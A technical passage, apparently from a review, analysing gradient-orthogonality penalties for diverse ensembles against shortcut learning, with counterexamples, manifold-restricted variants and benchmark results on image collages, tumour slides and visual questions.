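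Training a model to match human annotations can improve its explanations far more than its behaviour, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the explanations. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested such training on a dataset with artificial shortcuts. Losses that constrain explanations raised the share of importance in the relevant region by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Data augmentation based on the same annotations raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

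### Perturbations and robust gradients

One reply is to change the marked components and check the prediction itself. Heo and colleagues minimise

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big),$$

where $m$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies component by component, so the noise $\epsilon$ reaches only marked components. Moving the sky value from 1 to 0 drops the output of the cubic sky detector from 1 to 0, so this loss catches it. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is too hard for a large network. Heo and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, by a gradient search, or by interval bounds, which track the range of values each unit can take.

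For a simple class of two-input models, they proved that the gradient penalty controls the shortcut away from the training points only if the whole function is very smooth. Smoothing also weakens the response to the relevant feature. Perturbation is less effective when many inputs carry the shortcut. Suppose $D$ marked inputs equal the label and one relevant input equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training with random perturbations of unit variance gives each marked input the weight $1/(D+K)$ and the relevant one $K/(D+K)$. With $D=392$ and $K=10$, the marked inputs together still carry 97.5% of the weight, because independent noise in many inputs largely averages out.

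Combining the two penalties worked much better than using either alone on Heo and colleagues' version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image. Accuracy on the worst digit class was 46% with the gradient penalty, 51% with searched perturbations and 96% with both. The validation images also had scrambled decoys, so a user without such images could not tune the method this way.

In one set of skin lesion photographs, coloured patches appear only beside harmless lesions. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 56% to 67%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 80% to 63%. The combined method reached about 70% on both groups, so it still missed more cancers than ordinary training. *Right for Better Reasons* keeps the older form of loss but replaces input gradients with influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a prediction.

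Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest masked gradient in a neighbourhood of each example:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|^2.$$

If this gradient's length stays below $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, moving the marked components a distance $r$ within the neighbourhood changes the output by at most $\delta r$. A small gradient at $x$ alone does not guarantee this bound. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the worst-classified group.

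| Training | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty at the example | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| The same, plus perturbations with interval bounds | 88.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, random sampling | 88.9 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, gradient search | 89.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, interval bounds | 94.7 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

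The version with interval bounds beat the earlier methods on all three datasets, but it does not scale to networks as large as ResNet-18. The ranking of the other two versions is uncertain. On the plant-leaf dataset, for example, the results from random sampling had a standard deviation of 29 points.

On the synthetic data, masks for 20% of the training examples were enough. Masks that were too large did the most damage because they also covered relevant pixels, while masks that were too small did little damage. A few tight masks are therefore better than many loose ones. Ghitu and colleagues also warn that suppressing one of several shortcuts can make a model rely more on the others.

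### How far the objection reaches ensembles

None of these manipulation experiments used an ensemble, but the loan example carries over directly. Start with the weights $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and add $-20.5$ times $(0, 0.4, -1)$. The result is $(0.9, -8.1, 20.5)$, which is orthogonal to the original:

$$0.9\cdot0.9 - 0.1\cdot8.1 + 0\cdot20.5 = 0.$$

The two models make the same decision about every real applicant, yet the ensemble penalty counts them as perfectly diverse. A mask on gender would still penalise the use of gender, because the added term leaves the gender weight at 0.9. The ensemble penalty is more vulnerable here because a member can satisfy it just by turning its gradient in directions that never occur in the data. Ross and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their later ensemble paper and suggest comparing only the parts of the gradients that lie along the data manifold.

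The cubic sky detector causes a different failure. Two identical copies of it have zero gradients at every training photograph, so their dot product is zero. Their squared cosine is undefined, but the small constant that programs add to the denominator makes it zero too. Computing the penalty at slightly perturbed inputs, where the gradients are non-zero and parallel, would detect the copies. This borrows an idea from Ghitu and colleagues, who tested it only with masks.

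The theorem of Anders and colleagues shows that such solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Their image networks were trained with an explicit target for the gradient. Ensemble training applies a weaker pressure of the same kind, because changing the gradient without changing the predictions can also lower the loss. On the four-block collages, though, members trained with the penalty predicted the label from blocks that ordinary networks ignored, even when the other three blocks were random. Changing gradients only in directions absent from the data could not have produced those predictions.

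## Whether orthogonal gradients mean different features

Orthogonal gradients are neither necessary nor sufficient for two members to use different features. Linear models with two inputs are enough to show this.

### A counterexample in each direction

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ now be the blueness of two neighbouring patches of sky, and suppose that $x_1 = x_2$ in every real photograph, during and after training. One model outputs $2x_1$ and the other $2x_2$. Their gradients are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so the squared cosine is zero and the pair counts as perfectly diverse under the penalty. Yet both models detect sky, and they give the same output for every real photograph.

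Apart from their length, these gradients are the same as those of the sky detector and the shape detector. The training data also look the same, since in both cases two inputs always agree. The cases differ because a real photograph, the pigeon on the pavement, breaks the agreement between sky and shape, but the training set contains no example of this. The loan example had the same structure, but there the bank added the redundant column on purpose. Photographs contain many redundant neighbouring pixels, so members can become orthogonal just by using different single pixels of the same object.

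For the other direction, suppose a bird's plumage has shade $z_1$ and the light has brightness $z_2$, and the two vary independently. One input records the brightness of the bird and the other the brightness of a white wall behind it:

$$x_1 = z_1 + z_2, \qquad x_2 = z_2.$$

A model that reads off the plumage has to compute $x_1 - x_2$, which has the gradient $(1,-1)$. A model that reads off the light computes $x_2$, with the gradient $(0,1)$. Their squared cosine is

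$$\frac{(1\cdot0-1\cdot1)^2}{2\cdot1} = 0.5,$$

so the penalty pushes the two models away from the independent factors they have found. The reason lies in the noise behind the definition of local independence. Independent noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ is not independent noise in $z_1$ and $z_2$, because a disturbance of $x_2$ alone changes both models' outputs.

The penalty also favours a worse partner. If one member reads off the light, the members with zero penalty have gradients along $(1,0)$, so they output a multiple of $x_1$, which mixes plumage and light. The plain dot product is no better. It is $-1$ for the two pure models, so it favours them, but if the first input had been $z_1 - z_2$, it would have been $+1$ for models that read off these same two factors.

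The squared cosine therefore depends on which quantities the inputs record, not only on their units. Standardising each input would not remove this dependence.

### Classifiers over independent factors

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, proved a nonlinear version of the second counterexample. They define different features in terms of hidden variables rather than pixels. Two such variables, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, are orthogonal if they are statistically independent given the label and together correspond one-to-one with the input through a map that is smooth in both directions. In photographs of birds, for example, the background should give no information about the bird's outline once the label is known. The same data can have several such pairs.

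Their counterexample assumes that the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. Given the label, $Z_1$ has $k$ Gaussian components with means $y\mu_1$, and $Z_2$ has $m<k$ Gaussian components with means $y\mu_2$. All components are independent given the label and have variance 1. The input has two parts,

$$x_a = g\big(Z_1 - (Z_2, 0)\big), \qquad x_b = Z_2,$$

where $g$ is any smooth invertible function and $(Z_2,0)$ is $Z_2$ padded with zeros to length $k$. The best classifier that uses only $Z_1$ has log-odds $2\mu_1\cdot Z_1$, and the best one that uses only $Z_2$ has log-odds $2\mu_2\cdot Z_2$.

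The proof is short. Solving the first equation for $Z_1$ gives

$$Z_1 = g^{-1}(x_a) + (x_b, 0),$$

so the first classifier responds to $x_b$ as well as $x_a$, while the second responds only to $x_b$. The dot product of their gradients therefore comes entirely from $x_b$. There the second classifier's gradient is $2\mu_2$ and the first one's is $2\mu_1'$, where $\mu_1'$ contains the first $m$ components of $\mu_1$. The dot product is $4\,\mu_1'\cdot\mu_2$, whatever $g$ is. It is zero only if $\mu_1'$ and $\mu_2$ happen to be orthogonal, and the independence of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ does nothing to ensure that. Xu and colleagues differentiate probabilities instead of log-odds, which multiplies the dot product by a positive factor and does not affect the conclusion.

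They then hold the classifier that uses $Z_1$ fixed and ask which second classifier the squared-cosine penalty favours. Their numerical example has $k=3$, $m=2$ and all means equal to 1. (The numbers work if the matrix they print is the matrix of gradients rather than the map $g^{-1}$ itself.) With the five inputs named $a$ to $e$, the classifiers are:

| Uses | Half the log-odds | Accuracy | Squared cosine with the fixed classifier |
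|---|---|---|---|
| All of $Z_1$ (fixed) | $2a+5b+c+d+e$ | 96% | 1 |
| $Z_2$ | $d+e$ | 92% | $1/16$ |
| Two of the three components of $Z_1$ | $-a+d+e$ | 92% | $0$ |

The last two classifiers predict the label equally well, but the penalty is lower for the one that reuses part of $Z_1$ than for the one that uses an independent factor.

At a penalty strength of 0.1, that preference amounts to a difference of about 0.006 in the loss, so the example is not evidence that training would usually go wrong. But it does show that minimising the penalised loss doesn't always yield independent features. The general condition Xu and colleagues state for this result is slightly too weak. It requires a certain term to be negative, but if the term is too negative, the third gradient points against the first and the squared cosine rises again. This doesn't affect the numerical example.

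Their own method doesn't use gradients. When two factors are independent given the label and the classes are equally common, the log-odds from the two factors add up to the log-odds from the whole input. Subtracting the log-odds of a classifier that uses one factor from those of a classifier that uses the whole input therefore leaves the contribution of the other factor. Suppose the full classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) and a sky detector gives it 0.80 (4 to 1). Subtracting log-odds is the same as dividing odds, which gives 4.75 to 1, so everything other than the sky supports "bird" with a probability of 0.83. In a classifier of German credit applicants, using the method to remove the influence of age reduced a measure of unequal error rates from 0.33 to 0.18 and lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 75.4%.

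The method helps little against a perfect shortcut, because it needs a full classifier that uses all the features. A network trained on the bird photographs would use only the sky, and dividing its odds by the sky detector's would leave odds of 1 to 1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest gradient penalties as one way to train the full classifier.

### Features in the same place

The plumage-and-light problem does not arise in the four-block collages, because each feature has its own pixels. Real features often share pixels. An object's colour and shape, for example, are both visible only where the object is. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) argue that orthogonal gradients drive members towards different locations in the input, which may be a disadvantage when the features occupy the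 same area.

Models that use the same inputs can still be locally independent, as $2ab$ and $a^2-b^2$ are, which weakens the objection. With two neighbouring pixels, for example, a model of their total brightness has the gradient $(1,1)$, and a model of the edge between them has the gradient $(1,-1)$. Ross and colleagues tested a similar pair in 2018, with the rules $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x_2$ and $-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, and training with the penalty recovered both fairly well. But these rules were designed to be orthogonal, and nothing guarantees that a good colour detector and a good shape detector will have orthogonal gradients on photographs.

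Scimeca and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 networks on pictures of single objects whose colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label, and rewarded the networks for disagreeing on other pictures. Without that reward, every network relied on colour. When the other pictures were real ones in which the four features no longer coincided, between 84% and 99% of the networks still relied mainly on colour, depending on how the reward measured disagreement. With pictures from a generative model trained on the same data, the range was 89% to 96%. At most 2% of the networks relied mainly on shape in any version. Features that share a region were therefore hard to separate by rewarding disagreement too, but the experiments did not try a gradient penalty on such features, so they do not test the objection.

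How much location matters depends on where in the network the gradients are taken. Teney and colleagues compared gradients across pixel positions on the collages but across the output channels of a frozen ResNet on photographs. Each channel measures how strongly some learned pattern is present. The ResNet averages every channel over all $P$ positions before the classifiers see it. If $a_{cp}$ is the activity of channel $c$ at position $p$, the classifier receives

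$$h_c = \frac1P\sum_p a_{cp}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{cp}} = \frac1P\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_c}$$

for every position. A member cannot favour the top of the feature map over the bottom, and two members can differ only in how they use the channels.

This could help with colour and shape if the ResNet happens to keep them in separate channels. But the first counterexample applies again, because several channels may respond to sky and each member can use a different one. Success on the collages, where the features are in different places, is therefore weak evidence that the penalty will separate features when applied on top of a ResNet. Gradients that are orthogonal over channels also need not be orthogonal over pixels, because the layers in between change the angles, as the change from $z$ to $x$ did above.

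### Whether a gradient shows what a model uses

The models so far have been simple enough for their gradients to show which inputs they rely on, but this is less certain for trained image networks. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the common assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two new datasets, one that kept only the top-ranked pixels and one that kept only the bottom-ranked. They then trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. If large gradients mark the useful pixels, the difference should be positive.

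For small fully connected networks, the difference was positive on images of house numbers, but on images of clothing it was mostly no better than a random ranking would give. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients predicted the label worse than those with the smallest. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples did much better, with positive differences on all four datasets.

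As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, this test has a weakness because nobody knows which pixels a network relies on in real photographs. They therefore built BlockMNIST, in which each image stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern in random order. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they must have used only the digit. Yet their gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern. When the digit was always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

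Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage: the gradient at one image also covers places where the feature appears in other images. They proved that it occurs on a simplified dataset in which each image consists of $d$ blocks. One block, drawn at random from the first $d/2$, contains the signal, and the others contain only slight noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient has the same length in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the rest. With ten blocks, four fifths of the squared gradient falls on blocks that contain no signal in the given image.

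Leakage is less of a concern when training an ensemble than when explaining a single prediction, because the leaked parts of the gradient belong to features that the network uses in other images. In the theorem, the useless blocks get no gradient at all. But leakage can still distort the penalty. Suppose one member detects beaks and the other detects wings, and each feature can appear in the left or right half of a picture. Let $u$ and $v$ be the unit-length patterns within a half to which the two members respond. If the beak is on the left and the wings are on the right, gradients confined to the half containing each member's feature would be $(u,0)$ and $(0,v)$, which are orthogonal. Leaked gradients would be $(u,u)$ and $(v,v)$, with cosine $u\cdot v$. If beaks and wings share enough edges that $u\cdot v = 0.6$, leakage raises the squared cosine from 0 to 0.36.

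Each block in the collages has a fixed place, as in the version of BlockMNIST where the digit is always on top. Inspecting gradients to see which block a member uses, as Teney and colleagues did, is therefore more reliable on the collages than it would be on photographs.

### Gradients that change while the classifier does not

A more basic problem is that a member can get around a penalty on logit gradients by adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that $g$ can be any function, and that the loss and its gradient also stay the same.

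This is enough to defeat the penalty completely. With $x_1$ the sky and $x_2$ the shape again, let the first member have the logits $x_1$ for "bird" and $-x_1$ for "not bird". Let the second member add $x_2-|x_1|$ to both:

$$\text{bird: } x_1 + x_2 - |x_1|, \qquad \text{not bird: } -x_1 + x_2 - |x_1|.$$

For an image with blue sky, "bird" has the larger logit, and its gradient is $(1,0)$ in the first member and $(0,1)$ in the second. For an image without blue sky, "not bird" has the larger logit, and its gradients are $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The squared cosine is therefore zero at every training example. But the difference between the two logits is $2x_1$ in both members, so they give the same probabilities for every input, including unrealistic images, on which the members that used different patches of sky disagreed.

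Using the log-odds or the winning class's probability closes the loophole, as does subtracting the mean logit. A network that passes each logit through its own sigmoid does not have the loophole, because adding $g$ would change its probabilities. The loophole therefore affects only penalties on raw softmax logits, where it is easy to avoid.

These manipulations take deliberate effort, like the manipulated explanations of the bank and the image networks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes one that adds a term to VGG19, a pretrained image network. The term makes all the logits depend strongly on one corner of the last feature map without changing the network's output. Ordinary training doesn't favor adding such a term, but training with a penalty on logit gradients does.

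Srinivas and Fleuret go on to ask why the gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful at all. They argue that a logit can be read as the logarithm of a density, up to a constant, so its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class. When they trained networks to make these implied densities match the real images more closely, the gradients became more informative, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 72.2%, compared with 78.0% without the extra training. A logit's gradient may therefore show what a network implicitly treats as typical of a class better than it shows what the network relies on to choose between classes. Two ensemble members could differ in what they treat as typical and still rely on the same features to classify images.

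### Orthogonality without a penalty

Large image networks may have orthogonal gradients even without a penalty. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five publicly available ImageNet networks, three of them ResNets of different depths. The networks' gradient directions were close to orthogonal without being trained to be, but their decision boundaries aligned well with each other.

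This is not surprising with 150,528 input values, because small differences spread over many pixels can outweigh whatever the gradients have in common. On photographs, a squared cosine near zero is therefore not evidence that a penalty has worked, and the right comparison is with networks trained separately. The penalty may also have little effect, because if two members start with a cosine of 0.05, the squared cosine is only 0.0025 and its slope is also close to zero. Ross and colleagues found that a lower squared cosine went with less correlated errors, but they found this on tabular data with few inputs.

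In *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) trained networks to have gradients orthogonal to those of a fixed reference network. For a handful of images, they drew heat maps of the regions that contributed most to the prediction, and these regions were much the same for the orthogonal networks as for the reference. The maps give no sign that orthogonality made the networks rely on different parts of the image, but a few maps are weak evidence, and two networks can use different features within the same region.

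### Whether the members can be split further

A reviewer asked Teney and colleagues whether each member might be a mixture of simple and complex features. They conceded that nothing guarantees a separation with semantic or causal meaning. However, they consider it guaranteed that no member of a large enough collection can be split into simpler functions that are locally independent of each other. They cite the 2018 paper on maximal sets for this, but it contains no such theorem.

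The claim is false as it stands. One of the mixed orthogonal pairs that fit the two-feature bird data is enough to show it:

$$f_1 = 2x_1 - x_2, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac13x_1+\tfrac23x_2.$$

The set is also maximal, because with only two inputs, a third member whose gradient was orthogonal to the other two would have to be constant. But a maximal set can still contain a mixture, since $f_2$ is a weighted average of the sky detector and the shape detector, which are both accurate and locally independent of each other.

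The claim still fails if we don't require the parts to be accurate classifiers, because even the pure sky detector can then be split into two parts with orthogonal gradients: $x_1 = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)$.

The penalty recovered the pure rules in the 2018 experiments. In the simplest of them, the variety in the training data ruled out the mixtures. The training points came from the regions where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, and their magnitudes varied widely. A linear model with a negative weight on $x_1$ would mislabel points where $x_1$ is large and $x_2$ is close to zero. Accurate linear models therefore have no negative weights, and the only orthogonal pair without negative weights is the pure one. In the bird example, by contrast, both features are always at full strength, so $f_1$ can count shape as evidence against a bird without mislabeling any training examples.

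The same variety was present in a larger test with eight inputs and four rules, each using its own two inputs. Logistic regression, decision trees and two other standard methods labelled at least 99% of the training data correctly, but only 47% to 77% of the test examples on which a single rule set the label. The penalised networks closely recovered all four rules. Anyone hoping for a similar result should check whether the suspected features vary in strength separately, for example with some birds against a pale sky and others half hidden against a deep blue one.

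Members that cannot be split may still not be the ones a user wants. Teney and colleagues warn that with too few members, each may rely on a mix of robust and spurious features, while with too many, each may learn only part of a robust solution. The collection might then contain separate detectors for beaks, wings and tails, none of which recognises birds as well as a single model that uses all three features.

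## Restricting the penalty to directions in which real data vary

Two sky detectors that read neighbouring patches can have orthogonal gradients, because the penalty takes account of changes to one patch alone, which never happen in real photographs. Two proposals discount such changes. Ross and colleagues compare only the part of each gradient that lies along the data manifold. Teney and colleagues (2022) compare the whole gradients but add a second penalty on the part that leaves the manifold.

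### Hard projection and soft penalty

At an input $x$, the tangent directions of the manifold are the small changes that lead to other realistic inputs. Let them be the columns of a matrix $J(x)$. Ross and colleagues replace each gradient by its dot products with these directions, so the penalty becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(J^\top\nabla f,\;J^\top\nabla g)\big].$$

For the two patches of sky, the only tangent direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The gradients $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ both have component $\sqrt2$ along it, so projecting them raises the squared cosine from 0 to 1, as it should for two models that always agree.

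The result depends on which tangent vectors go into $J$. In the plumage-and-light example, the vector $(1,0)$ changes only the plumage and $(1,1)$ changes only the light. With these as columns, the two pure models get the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are orthogonal. But choosing these vectors requires already knowing the factors. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, would return two perpendicular vectors of length 1, which leave the angle between the gradients unchanged. Learning the manifold therefore helps with redundant inputs but doesn't solve the problem of mixed ones.

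Ross and colleagues demonstrated the hard projection only on a curved surface in three dimensions, where they knew the tangents. The ordinary penalty barely changed the members' boundaries along the surface, while the projected penalty made those boundaries as different as possible. For real data, they suggest estimating the tangents with PCA or an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them.

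When Teney and colleagues tried hard projection on small neural networks, it failed completely, which they put down to the difficulty of optimising under such a strict constraint. Their alternative adds a term for each member,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}} = \big\|P\,\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the manifold's tangent directions. For the patches of sky, $(2,0)$ projects to $(1,1)$. The remainder is $(1,-1)$, so the penalty is 2. The model $x_1+x_2$ gives the same output for every real photograph and has no penalty. If both sky detectors move to $(1,1)$, however, their gradients coincide and the squared-cosine penalty is at its maximum, so the pair can satisfy both penalties only if one member finds another feature.

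The soft penalty also makes members less sensitive to unrealistic changes, such as a change to a single pixel. The hard projection leaves that sensitivity out of the penalty without reducing it.

With PCA, $P = VV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the leading directions, so the projection is the same at every image. Teney and colleagues also used a variational autoencoder (VAE), for which $P$ is the derivative of the reconstruction with respect to the image. They apply it by passing the gradient through the autoencoder's layers as if it were a small change to the image. They multiply by the weights without adding the biases, set entries to zero wherever a ReLU is off for that image, and scale by the slope of the final sigmoid. This projection varies from image to image, so it can follow a curved manifold.

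### Eight members on the collages

The full method has three stages:

1. Train all members with the prediction loss, the squared cosine and the manifold penalty.
2. Switch off both penalties and fine-tune the members on masked images. In each image, assign every pixel to the member with the largest gradient there. Each member keeps its own pixels and sees values from other images in place of the rest.
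3. Take the two members with the highest accuracy on an out-of-distribution validation set and merge their masks. Train a new model from scratch on the pixels that either mask keeps, and repeat with further pairs while accuracy rises, usually two or three times.

The masks keep the members different after the penalties are turned off. The third stage, which Teney and colleagues call distillation, produces one model that can use several chosen features. Averaging the members' predictions instead failed completely on the collages.

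The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the harder blocks and the average over all four. As in 2021, the authors used the test labels to pick the best model for each test set, and each figure is that model's accuracy.

| Training | Members | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | – | 92.4 | 68.6 | 85.5 |
| No penalty | 8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Squared cosine | 8 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 63.0 |
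| Dot product | 8 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 64.2 |
| Squared cosine | 1,024 | 58.1 | 63.0 | 71.9 |
| Dot product | 128 | 84.9 | 61.5 | 79.2 |
| Squared cosine and manifold penalty, PCA | 8 | 69.8 | 60.0 | 72.3 |
| Squared cosine and manifold penalty, VAE | 8 | 85.1 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| The same, after masked fine-tuning | 8 | 90.9 | 67.4 | 84.8 |
| The same, after three rounds of combination | 8 | 92.3 | 68.5 | 85.4 |

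With orthogonality alone, the gradient maps show that each member responds to only one or a few pixels. There are many ways to pick a few pixels from a digit, which explains why even 1,024 members left most of the house numbers unused. With the manifold penalty, the maps cover whole regions of the image, even though the members are fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Four members were enough for high accuracy on all four test sets.

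The constraint mainly reduces the number of members needed. Without it, 128 members trained with the dot product averaged 79.2%, more than eight constrained members reached before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then added 8.6 points, bringing the constrained members to 84.8%. The comparison doesn't include a fine-tuned version of the 128 members, so it doesn't show how much of the 84.8% depends on the constraint.

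Results were good with four to 24 members and got worse beyond that. Teney and colleagues had estimated from the distances between neighbouring images that the 256-pixel collages vary in about 23.8 dimensions. They read the agreement as support for the theory, since a 24-dimensional space has room for at most 24 orthogonal gradients. The support is weaker than it looks because they had also given their PCA and VAE 24 dimensions, which partly set the limit in advance. Slightly exceeding the limit should also do little harm, because the gradients can still be nearly orthogonal. The decline is at least as likely to come from a shortage of directions that predict the label.

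The method also raised average accuracy on the features of a frozen ResNet-18 from 62.6% without penalties to more than 85%, against an upper bound of 95.1%.

### The same penalty, ten points apart

Eight members trained with the dot product averaged 64.2% in this 2022 comparison, but 73.7% in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021). Three quarters of the difference comes from the house numbers, where accuracy was 82.1% in 2021 and 53.5% in 2022. The standard deviation over runs in 2021 was 6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

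Teney and colleagues changed both the images and the network between their 2021 and 2022 papers. In 2021, they shrank the collages by keeping the nearest pixel, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. For the 2022 paper, they regenerated the collages with bilinear downsampling, which blends neighbouring pixels. They then normalised the local contrast, because blending had reduced it unevenly, and added faint noise to dark pixels. They also used a network with one hidden layer of eight units.

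Harder features cannot be the reason, because the upper bound for house numbers rose from 89.7% to 92.4%, so the new network could learn them well when nothing else predicted the label. The blending is a more likely cause. It makes neighbouring pixels more alike, which gives members more ways to have orthogonal gradients while all using the digit. The deficit disappears with many members, which fits this explanation. In 2022, 128 members averaged 79.2%, and in 2021, 96 members averaged 78.5%. But no experiment changed the images and the network separately, so the smaller network may also have contributed.

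Teney and colleagues chose the smoother images because they suit the assumption of a data manifold. The new data therefore favoured the new method and may have made the old one perform worse. The constraint's 76.2% is 12 points above 64.2% but only 2.5 points above the 2021 result, and neither difference isolates the constraint's effect. The 64.2% figure also does not represent the general performance of the dot-product penalty with eight members.

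### Tumours and questions about photographs

WILDS-Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue, each labelled as tumour or normal. The training, validation and test images come from different hospitals. In the benchmark's own experiments, ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their seed varied widely in accuracy on the hospitals not used in training.

Teney and colleagues froze the first of these networks and trained 12 linear classifiers on its 1,024 output features. Hard projection worked here, although it had failed with small neural networks. With linear classifiers, the penalty acts directly on the weights, which probably makes it much easier to optimise. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier in per cent.

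| Training | Validation hospitals | Test hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.9 | 68.4 |
| Orthogonality | 85.3 | 74.6 |
| Soft manifold penalty, VAE | 85.4 | 80.3 |
| Hard projection, VAE | 88.2 | 76.3 |
| Soft manifold penalty, PCA | 87.8 | 79.0 |
| Hard projection, PCA | 88.4 | 81.6 |
| The same, with fine-tuning and distillation | 88.4 | 82.5 |

The frozen network therefore contained useful features that its own classifier had not used. The penalty also produced some classifiers worse than the baseline, and the best one on the validation hospitals was usually not the best on the test hospitals. Choosing a classifier on the validation hospitals would lose some of the gain, so Teney and colleagues suggest using a small labelled sample from the target hospital to choose it.

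The first network's gain of 14.1 points, shown in the table, was unusually large. When they repeated the experiment with all ten networks, it was the second-largest gain from the full method, whose gains ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points with a mean of 6.8. On average, hard projection with PCA gained 6.0 points, the soft penalty with PCA 5.5 and orthogonality alone 2.6. So restricting the gradients to the manifold more than doubled the benefit of orthogonality, and hard and soft restrictions worked about equally well.

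The choice of pretrained network mattered about as much as the method. Without any penalty, test accuracy ranged from 60.2% to 78.5% across the ten pretrained networks. Someone with enough test labels to pick the best of 12 classifiers could instead use them to pick the 78.5% network. The fairer measure of the gain on this dataset is therefore the increase from 78.5% to the 84.3% that the full method reached on its best network. NoisyStudent, which trains on its own predicted labels for unlabelled images, reached 86.7% on the same benchmark.

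The third test used GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Its variant GQA-OOD separates questions with common answers from those with rare answers, where guessing the usual answer fails. Teney and colleagues applied the method to 2,048 frozen image features, starting with yes/no questions. With three members, the best member's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 68.7% on ordinary validation questions and from 66.5% to 72.5% on questions with rare answers. Orthogonality alone reached only 67.1% on questions with rare answers. Adding more members did not steadily improve accuracy, and with eight members it was 69.1% on these questions.

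The gain on rare answers did not appear on the full range of questions. The best of three members improved from 49.7% to about 51% on ordinary questions, but accuracy on rare answers fell slightly, from 35.6% to 35.2% or lower. In the yes/no experiment, the members' heat maps became less alike, and their average rank correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.59. Orthogonality alone had lowered it to 0.57, so the manifold penalty improved accuracy without making the members use more varied regions.

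### What the unlabelled images contribute

Teney and colleagues learned the manifold of the collages from the training and test images together, without their labels. They included the test images so that the data would cover all combinations of the four blocks, which the training images alone do not.

In the two-feature bird data, with $x_1$ the sky and $x_2$ the shape again, the training photographs vary only along $(1,1)$. On a manifold learned from them, sky and shape would be redundant, just like two patches of sky. The pure sky detector, with gradient $(1,0)$, would have a manifold penalty of $\tfrac12$, and the mixed model, with gradient $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, would have none, so the constraint would favour the model that doesn't separate the features. Adding photographs of birds against walls and of empty blue skies introduces variation along $(1,-1)$, and both pure detectors then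 have zero penalty.

A few such photographs may not be enough. Suppose half of the images show birds, and sky and shape disagree in a share $s$ of all images, equally often for birds and non-birds. The direction $(1,-1)$ then accounts for a share $s$ of the total variance. A PCA that keeps only enough directions to explain 85% of the variance, about what the collage PCA retained, would drop this direction whenever $s$ is below 15%. Real collages are less extreme, because each block also varies within its class, but PCA can still drop a rare combination.

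The constraint therefore requires unlabelled images in which the shortcut fails, as well as any information the user needs to choose among the members. The 2021 method used only the training images, so part of the improvement since then may come from the extra images. Learning the manifold from the training images alone would be a simple way to measure how much.

### Disagreement on unlabelled images

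If such images are available, a more direct way to use them is to train members to agree on the labelled data and differ on the unlabelled data. This needs no input gradients or model of the manifold.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, first trains one model normally. It then trains a second with the added loss

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

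on each unlabelled image, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to "bird". The loss is lowest when the models confidently disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues train the models in sequence because training them together was unstable.

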